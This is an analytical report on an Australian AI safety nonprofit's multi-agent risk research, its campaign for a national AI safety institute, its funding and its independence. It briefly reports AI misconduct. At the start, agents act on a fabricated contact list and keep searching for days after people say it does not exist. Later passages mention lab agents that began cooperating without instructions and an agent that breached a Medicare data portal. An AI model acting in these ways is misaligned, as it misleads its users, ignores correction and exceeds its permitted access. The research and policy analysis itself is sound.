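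Every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. They spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. One tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. Each agent had lost more than eight hours of working time before a person ended the search.

*SoK* (2026), a paper on the security of multi-agent systems, cautions that a failure among several agents need not depend on their interaction. Language models also make things up when they work alone, so o3's original error was an ordinary one. The interaction probably made it much worse, because the empty file gave the other agents something that looked like independent evidence. A label showing who had created the file, and on what basis, might have stopped the search early. The Village already used models from different companies, but this was not enough, and Reid and colleagues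 conclude that such variety can weaken this kind of spread without preventing it.

### What kind of evidence the reports offer

Both reports are catalogues that Gradient built from existing studies and discussions with experts. For the second, it consulted ten people about industry practice and received detailed comments from five reviewers, including its own chief executive. Neither report estimates how often agents fail together in Australian workplaces or includes a trial of whether staged testing makes failures less common. The authors present their remedies as options that could work in principle and say their selection of risks is incomplete.

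The figures in the 2026 report come from other researchers. Cemri and colleagues found that about a third of the failures they studied in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. This is a share of failures, so a company cannot use it to work out how often its own agents will fail. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This is good evidence that a second model is a weaker check than it looks, although the study compared separate models rather than agents working together.

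In mid-2026 there were also few systems of coordinating agents to measure. The companies that Gradient consulted had many agents but seldom designed them to work together. Agents may more often interact by accident. Gradient has since written about agents in the leading AI laboratories that were each meant to work alone, but found one another during training and testing and began to cooperate without explicit instructions. Companies also have reason to keep quiet about embarrassing failures, so the shortage of reported cases is weak evidence that the risk is small. Publishing a catalogue of failure modes before there is good data seems reasonable when companies are already buying agents, but the six it lists are not necessarily the six most common.

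### Who has used the reports

The most prestigious citation is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI that more than 30 countries back. It cites Gradient's first report once, for the point that agents with the same underlying model may fail in the same way, then says that evidence of such failures in deployed systems is still limited. This is a passing reference that uses one of Gradient's six failure modes and none of its testing method. The same section cites an earlier report by Hammond and colleagues five times.

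Gradient's second report cites the assessment as the scientific consensus that interactions between agents bring further risks. Gradient was among the assessment's Australian contributors, according to *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page about it from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The consensus rests on many other sources, so the circularity is slight, but the two documents are not entirely independent evidence of these risks.

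Trade coverage shows that the reports reached people, but not that people used them. InnovationAus' *Multi-agent AI ratcheting up adoption and risk* quotes the lead author and repeats the advice on staged testing. HCAMag's *New report warns of rising risks in multi-agent AI deployments* introduces the work to human resources managers with a quote from Caetano that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had also used. Parts of GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) follow the department's announcement almost word for word.

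The government has made more use of the work. The department commissioned the second report as a follow-up to the first. On the day the second report came out, Solomon (2026) turned it into advice for business in *When AI agents interact*, written on behalf of the National AI Centre. She tells organisations to evaluate their agents together as a system, to agree on safeguards with other organisations before their agents interact, and to assume that an agent that connects to anonymous parties may come under attack. These steps closely match the three tiers. Solomon also says the Centre will publish new guidance on AI agents. If that guidance includes a question about whether a business's systems will interact with other agents, it will fill the gap in the screening tool, and Gradient will have a fairly clear outcome within government.

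The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which paid for the research, lost some of its meaning when summarising it. On its web page for the first report, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), the department writes that the six failure modes "result from a lack of validity". That is wrong because the failures come from the way agents interact, while validity is a property of the tests that people use to look for them. The department last updated the page in June 2026, almost a year after the report was published. In its summary of the second report, it describes the contact list example and then suggests using a variety of models, without mentioning that the agents in the example already did. A busy manager who reads only the summary will probably misstate the research too.

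Other institutions have reached similar conclusions, but this is poor evidence that Gradient influenced them, because the idea was already in circulation. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports on a 67-page standards profile in which Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity argues that approaches centred on models cannot deal adequately with agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) makes "multi-agent stability" one of ten principles for managing agents and lists multi-agent systems among the areas where practice is least mature.

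### Was it a world first?

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources calls the 2026 report a "world-first systematic technical framework", but it was not the first systematic treatment of the subject. Hammond and colleagues published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* in February 2025, five months before Gradient's first report, and identified seven risk factors, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Gradient's first report cites Hammond and colleagues on what happens when agents have conflicting goals, and draws on Cemri and colleagues' earlier study for its account of poor communication.

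In full, the department claims only that the framework is the first to map selected risks and controls, and who can act on them, when agents interact. Mapping who can act is the most distinctive part of the report and may well be new. But a claim with this many qualifications is hard to test, and being first would not show that the three tiers help anyone make a better decision. The department also says none of the failure modes is entirely new, then contradicts this with a heading about "an entirely new set of risks". The first statement is closer to the truth, since groupthink and price-fixing are much older than AI. But having to look for them in software, which can act faster than people can intervene, is new for most companies.

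### Gradient's other technical work on safety

Both reports are about agents in use, so they mostly concern what Gradient's 2023 submission calls application risk. Gradient's work with the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how abilities form in AI models during training, is closer to development risk because it aims to detect capabilities early. A reliable early warning would ease the concern about unpredictable abilities that Gradient raised in the submission, but it would be useful mainly to people with access to a model during training, and few of them are in Australia.

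Gradient has also taken part in international joint testing exercises, which help check whether tests are valid. If two competent teams run the same test on the same agent and reach different verdicts, the test needs work before any company relies on it. In late 2026 Gradient was looking for partners and funders for three further research programmes. The two multi-agent reports would gain most from field data on how often agents fail together in real workplaces and whether companies that test in stages have fewer failures than similar companies that do not.

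## The campaign for an Australian AI safety institute, and the question of independence

Gradient helped to campaign for the Australian AI Safety Institute, whose first publication was Gradient's 2026 report on AI agents. Gradient's impact report lists four formal submissions since July 2023, to the Treasury, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy. It also lists a paper written with Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns on catastrophic risks, and a joint presentation to the department in Canberra. The government announced the safety institute in November 2025, and Gradient says the safety institute's scope was "closely aligned" with what Gradient had proposed. That is fair for Gradient's 2025 proposal, but in 2023 Gradient had asked for a much more powerful body.

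### What Gradient asked for

In July 2023, before any country had an AI safety institute, McCalman and colleagues proposed a government body with the technical expertise to advise ministers and help existing regulators, so that each regulator did not have to hire its own AI specialists. The body would also "create and potentially enforce regulation for frontier model development". Developers would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with medicines. Countries would agree on standards for acceptable models and could enforce them through licences and legal liability. McCalman and colleagues suggested that Australia start by sponsoring a resolution at the United Nations.

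Three months later, in their paper for the British summit, Caetano and Simpson-Young instead asked for a lean international body that would set minimum safety standards for frontier models and certify that each country's rules met them. They recommended diplomatic leadership for Australia and did not mention a national institute. Gradient leaves this paper out of its list of contributions to the campaign.

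By September 2025 the Productivity Commission had proposed that rules specific to AI should be a last resort, and that the government should pause its plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025) calls these recommendations "fundamentally flawed". It says that "AI" in the Commission's principles could be replaced with a new form of transport without changing anything else. Gradient concluded that the Commission was treating AI as a conventional technology, one that regulators can understand, that they can control one use at a time, and that changes slowly enough for them to review the law. It argued that the most advanced AI meets none of these conditions.

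The test proves less than Gradient suggests. General principles are supposed to apply across subjects, and "regulate in proportion to the risk" is good advice for both trains and AI. Gradient's case depends on its evidence that advanced AI is different, taken mostly from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report: abilities that may improve very quickly, uses that nobody foresaw, and developers who understand little of how their own models work.

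Given that evidence, Gradient wanted a national body to research, monitor and measure AI, so that the government would know enough to regulate well and could intervene quickly if necessary. It wrote that the most urgent step was "not necessarily to impose broad, mandatory regulations today". Gradient did not explain why its position had changed since 2023, when it drew nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same uncertainty and wanted developers to carry the burden of proof.

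Politics may be part of the reason for the campaign, since an institute would avoid the dispute over Australia's proposed AI rules. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) notes that an American technology lobby had complained to the Trump administration about those rules.

### What the government created

The government gave the AI safety institute A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that, according to *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefs from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information. The institute is a branch of the department and has four teams. One tracks emerging risks and harms, one tests advanced models, one advises agencies and regulators, and one manages relations with regulators and follows what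 they do about the risks.

| What Gradient asked for | Year | What the government created |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help for existing regulators | 2023 | Yes, the main job of two of the four teams |
| A body to research, monitor and measure AI | 2025 | Largely, with more emphasis on testing and monitoring than on basic research |
| Australian leadership on international standards | 2023 | Partly, through joint testing and agreements with Britain and Canada |
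| Power to make, and perhaps enforce, rules for frontier models | 2023 | No |
| Proof from developers that a model is safe before release | 2023 | No |
| Substantial investment | 2025 | About A$7.5 million a year |

The government was at first vague about the institute's role in enforcement. Ayres and Charlton (2025), the responsible ministers, promised in their joint release, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". Three months later, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told Charlton that the institute was not a compliance or enforcement body and had no statutory powers. The institute works with the leading AI laboratories under memorandums of understanding, according to the department, so its access to their models depends on their goodwill.

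The safety institute's budget is small by international standards. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, compared it with about A$460 million for the British institute in a single spending review and about A$11 million a year for Singapore's. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) had proposed between A$8 million and A$50 million a year, and the government chose an amount just below the bottom of that range. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, independent member of parliament Kate Chaney has since argued for up to A$100 million a year.

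The institute still started quickly. Charlton said in *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech to the event of that name, that the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month.

### Who moved the government

The main reason the ministers gave for creating the institute was that Australia had committed to it in Seoul in May 2024, when countries at an AI summit agreed to create or expand such institutes. Ayres and Charlton both said this at a press conference (Ayres 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*), and neither mentioned a campaigner. The department's brief from the day before also cites Australia's international declarations. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a university centre that works on AI policy, linked the announcement to a 2024 commitment too.

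But ministers like to present a decision as a promise kept, and the Seoul commitment does not explain why Australia took 18 months to act on it. Australians for AI Safety said in *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) that every other country that signed had already delivered. The government changed its industry minister in May 2025. It also needed a safety policy for its National AI Plan, which was due a week after the institute was announced, and the department described the institute as a key element of the plan's approach to regulation. The government preferred existing laws to a new AI Act, and an institute was a fairly easy way to show that it took the risks seriously.

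Campaigners had kept public attention on the promise. At a Senate hearing in August 2024, Greg Sadler, who heads Good Ancestors and speaks for Australians for AI Safety, argued for an institute. So did Soroush Pour, who runs a company that tests AI models, and Lee Hickin, then at Microsoft and now director of the National AI Centre. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024) reports that more than 40 experts made a joint submission. Senator David Pocock recommended an institute, but neither major party took a position, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in March 2025, and the Business Council of Australia and other bodies also called for an institute.

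The list of supporters is slightly shorter than it looks. Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?*, a reprint of the article in The Strategist, credits it to Sadler. Because the Australian Strategic Policy Institute publishes The Strategist, the article might otherwise seem to show that a national security think tank had reached the same view independently.

After the announcement, Sadler credited the "hundreds of AI experts, researchers and concerned citizens" who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted politicians. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), which quotes him, does not name Gradient. Gradient says "many organisations and partners contributed".

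Gradient can fairly claim to have been early, since its first submission came ten months before Seoul. Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* shows that it also had access, noting that Simpson-Young sat on the temporary expert group that the government consulted about its proposed guardrails. The match in scope is weaker evidence of influence, because Britain already had an institute that monitored and tested advanced AI, and Australian officials could have copied that idea. Ayres said in November that officials had been working on the design for months, so they probably started before Gradient's September submission, which in any case went to the Productivity Commission.

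Australia would probably have created an institute even without Gradient. Gradient may have made the case more credible to officials who would have discounted a campaign with no technical organisation behind it, but neither minister's account shows how much this mattered.

The government has since moved towards what Gradient wanted in 2023. In November 2026 Anthony Albanese proposed mandatory AI safety rules, after an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal. An expert quoted in Monash University's *Monash experts* (2026) welcomed the move away from company self-reporting, which he said had failed in the Medicare case. One serious incident may have done more to advance mandatory rules than years of submissions. Submissions can still matter after an incident, because officials who suddenly need a policy tend to look at proposals they already have.

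### Influence by invitation

Gradient also tries to influence policy by bringing people together. It helped to organise the first Australian AI Safety Forum, held at the University of Sydney in November 2024 with a US$20,000 grant from the American funder Open Philanthropy. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (2024) reports that Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department, opened the event. Gradient Institute says the second Forum, in July 2026, had 329 participants and 79 speakers and was about three times the size of the first.

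The Forum reaches the right people. Chelle Adamson, who spoke there in 2024, was the department's contact for the February 2026 brief on setting up the institute. This does not show that the Forum changed her mind, since the organisers may have invited her because she already worked on AI policy. In 2026 Charlton used the Forum to give the most detailed public account so far of the institute's work, including its project with Gradient on AI agents.

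The department sponsored the 2026 Forum through a A$75,000 contract with Gradient. Weatherall reports strong support there for a much larger institute budget, which amounted to asking the department for more money. This is a mildly reassuring sign that sponsorship did not keep criticism out.

### Who pays for Gradient

Gradient had revenue of A$2.0 million and the equivalent of 7.2 full-time staff in 2023, the latest year in CivicGraph's charity-register figures. Stoago, a website that compiles federal contracts, has later figures for Gradient's income from those contracts.

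| Year | Revenue | Surplus or loss | New federal contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A$2.5 million | A$519,000 | A$11,000 |
| 2021 | A$2.2 million | A$333,000 | None listed |
| 2022 | A$2.4 million | A$342,000 | A$23,000 |
| 2023 | A$2.0 million | −A$10,000 | A$220,000 |
| 2024 | No figure | No figure | A$389,000 |
| 2025 | No figure | No figure | A$710,000 |
| 2026, part of the year | No figure | No figure | A$443,000 |

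Government money made up about 11% of Gradient's revenue in 2023. The share has probably grown, since Gradient won more than three times as much federal work in 2025 as in 2023, but outsiders can't calculate it without later accounts.

Stoago puts the federal total since 2020 at A$1.7 million. This may be slightly too high, because CivicGraph lists one A$163,000 contract twice under the same number, and Stoago also has two entries for that amount. The department accounts for just over half. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security, accounts for A$484,000, and the Department of Defence for A$194,000. Both have mostly bought training. Agencies awarded about two-thirds of the contracts by limited tender, meaning they approached suppliers of their choice instead of advertising the work. This is common for specialist work, but it makes good relations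 with officials valuable.

IAG has given Gradient what the impact report calls "significant financial grant support" since the beginning, but the report does not state the amount. The charity register shows only A$15,000 in donations for 2023, so IAG's grants are presumably recorded under another heading. Google.org pays for the public education programme and paid for the earlier work with charities. The rest of Gradient's funding comes from advice and training for companies and state agencies, and from smaller research grants.

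### Can it be independent of the people it advises?

Gradient calls itself independent and says its staff bring perspectives free of "commercial or political agendas" to international standards work. But many of the governments and large companies whose decisions it wants to change pay it.

No public evidence shows that a client has ever made Gradient change a finding. A more realistic worry is that Gradient might choose its subjects, or moderate its recommendations, with future work in mind. In 2023, when it had little federal work, it told the department bluntly that the approach in its discussion paper would manage risks badly. It backed away from demanding mandatory rules while its government income was growing. The timing proves little, because mandatory rules had also become harder to win and Gradient still attacked the Productivity Commission's recommendations in 2025. However, the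 Commission is not among the clients that Stoago lists.

The campaign for the institute creates a more specific conflict, because Gradient urged the government to spend money on AI safety expertise, which Gradient sells. Gradient also produced the new institute's first publication, under a A$270,000 contract. Nothing about this is improper, since few Australian organisations could have done the work and Gradient had said openly that it hoped to collaborate with the institute. But the September 2025 submission describes Gradient as an independent nonprofit without mentioning that the department was a client. One contract had run from March to June that year, and another began in September. Disclosing this would have let readers judge Gradient's independence for themselves.

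Gradient's commercial ties raise similar questions. Google, which funds Gradient through Google.org, is one of the developers whose influence on the British summit had worried Caetano and Simpson-Young. Gradient reports that it has also become a delivery partner in the Buy Australian AI Partnership. The partnership aims to get organisations to buy more AI from Australian companies. Its main sponsor is the National AI Centre, and its founding partners include Australia's four largest banks, among them Commonwealth Bank, a longstanding Gradient client. Gradient could use its role to insist on safe products, but the programme's success depends on sales.

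Gradient replies that it sells no AI products, has no shareholders, and can do research independently because of IAG's grants. Selling no products removes an important temptation, since Gradient gains nothing directly when a client picks one model over another. But it sells advice and training, and would lose work if clients decided that AI was harmless or not worth using. Having no shareholders means that nobody can take out the profits, but staff still need salaries, and losing a large client would hurt the finances of a small organisation that roughly broke even in 2023.

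The grants are the strongest part of the reply if they are large and come without conditions. Gradient could settle this by publishing the amounts and terms. Even then, IAG is a large user of AI in an industry that Gradient studies, and a partner in one of its research projects on socially responsible insurance. Gradient's best protection may be that it publishes much of its work, so others can check the reasoning regardless of who paid for it, though they can't do this for confidential advice.

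### Distance from lobbying

Gradient spent years trying to persuade the government to create an institute. This is lobbying if the word means trying to get officials to adopt a policy, which is hard to reconcile with Simpson-Young's "deliberate distance from lobbying". Simpson-Young presumably means something narrower, such as arguing for whatever benefits a paying client, and Gradient's submissions do not appear to do that.

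Gradient's methods also differ from those of a campaign group. It mostly wrote submissions and sat on expert groups. Good Ancestors describes an "inside game" of meetings with politicians and advisers and an "outside game" with the media, churches and unions. It says officials sometimes tell it in private that they have heard similar ideas elsewhere, which it takes as a sign that its outside work is reaching them. Open Philanthropy recommended US$582,000 over two years for Good Ancestors' advocacy.

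But Gradient also wrote a paper with Good Ancestors and presented to the department in a joint session. The two organisations seem to have divided the work, with Gradient supplying technical authority and Good Ancestors most of the political pressure. This is a sensible way to run a campaign, but it means Gradient could keep its distance from lobbying partly because Good Ancestors did most of it. It would be more accurate for Gradient to say "We advocate for policies that we think the evidence supports", which would also fit better with the heading "Advocating for systems change".

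### What outsiders say about Gradient

No independent evaluation of Gradient as a whole appears to be public. Many of the outsiders who have commented on particular pieces of its work have ties to it. Charlton praised the agents project and acknowledged Caetano in his Forum speech, but his department had paid for the project. Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, mentioned but did not assess the same project in her article on the government's institute. Gradient described her in 2020 as one of its fellows, and she contributed to its 2023 submission.

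Gradient's home page has a long list of organisations that "trust" it, including clients, funders and both foundation members. Open Philanthropy's US$20,000 is a small sign of confidence from a funder that knows the field, though the money was for an event. Good Ancestors polled 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy in late 2025, but Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports their views on the government's new institute rather than on Gradient. They worried that red tape would put off the institute's best recruits.
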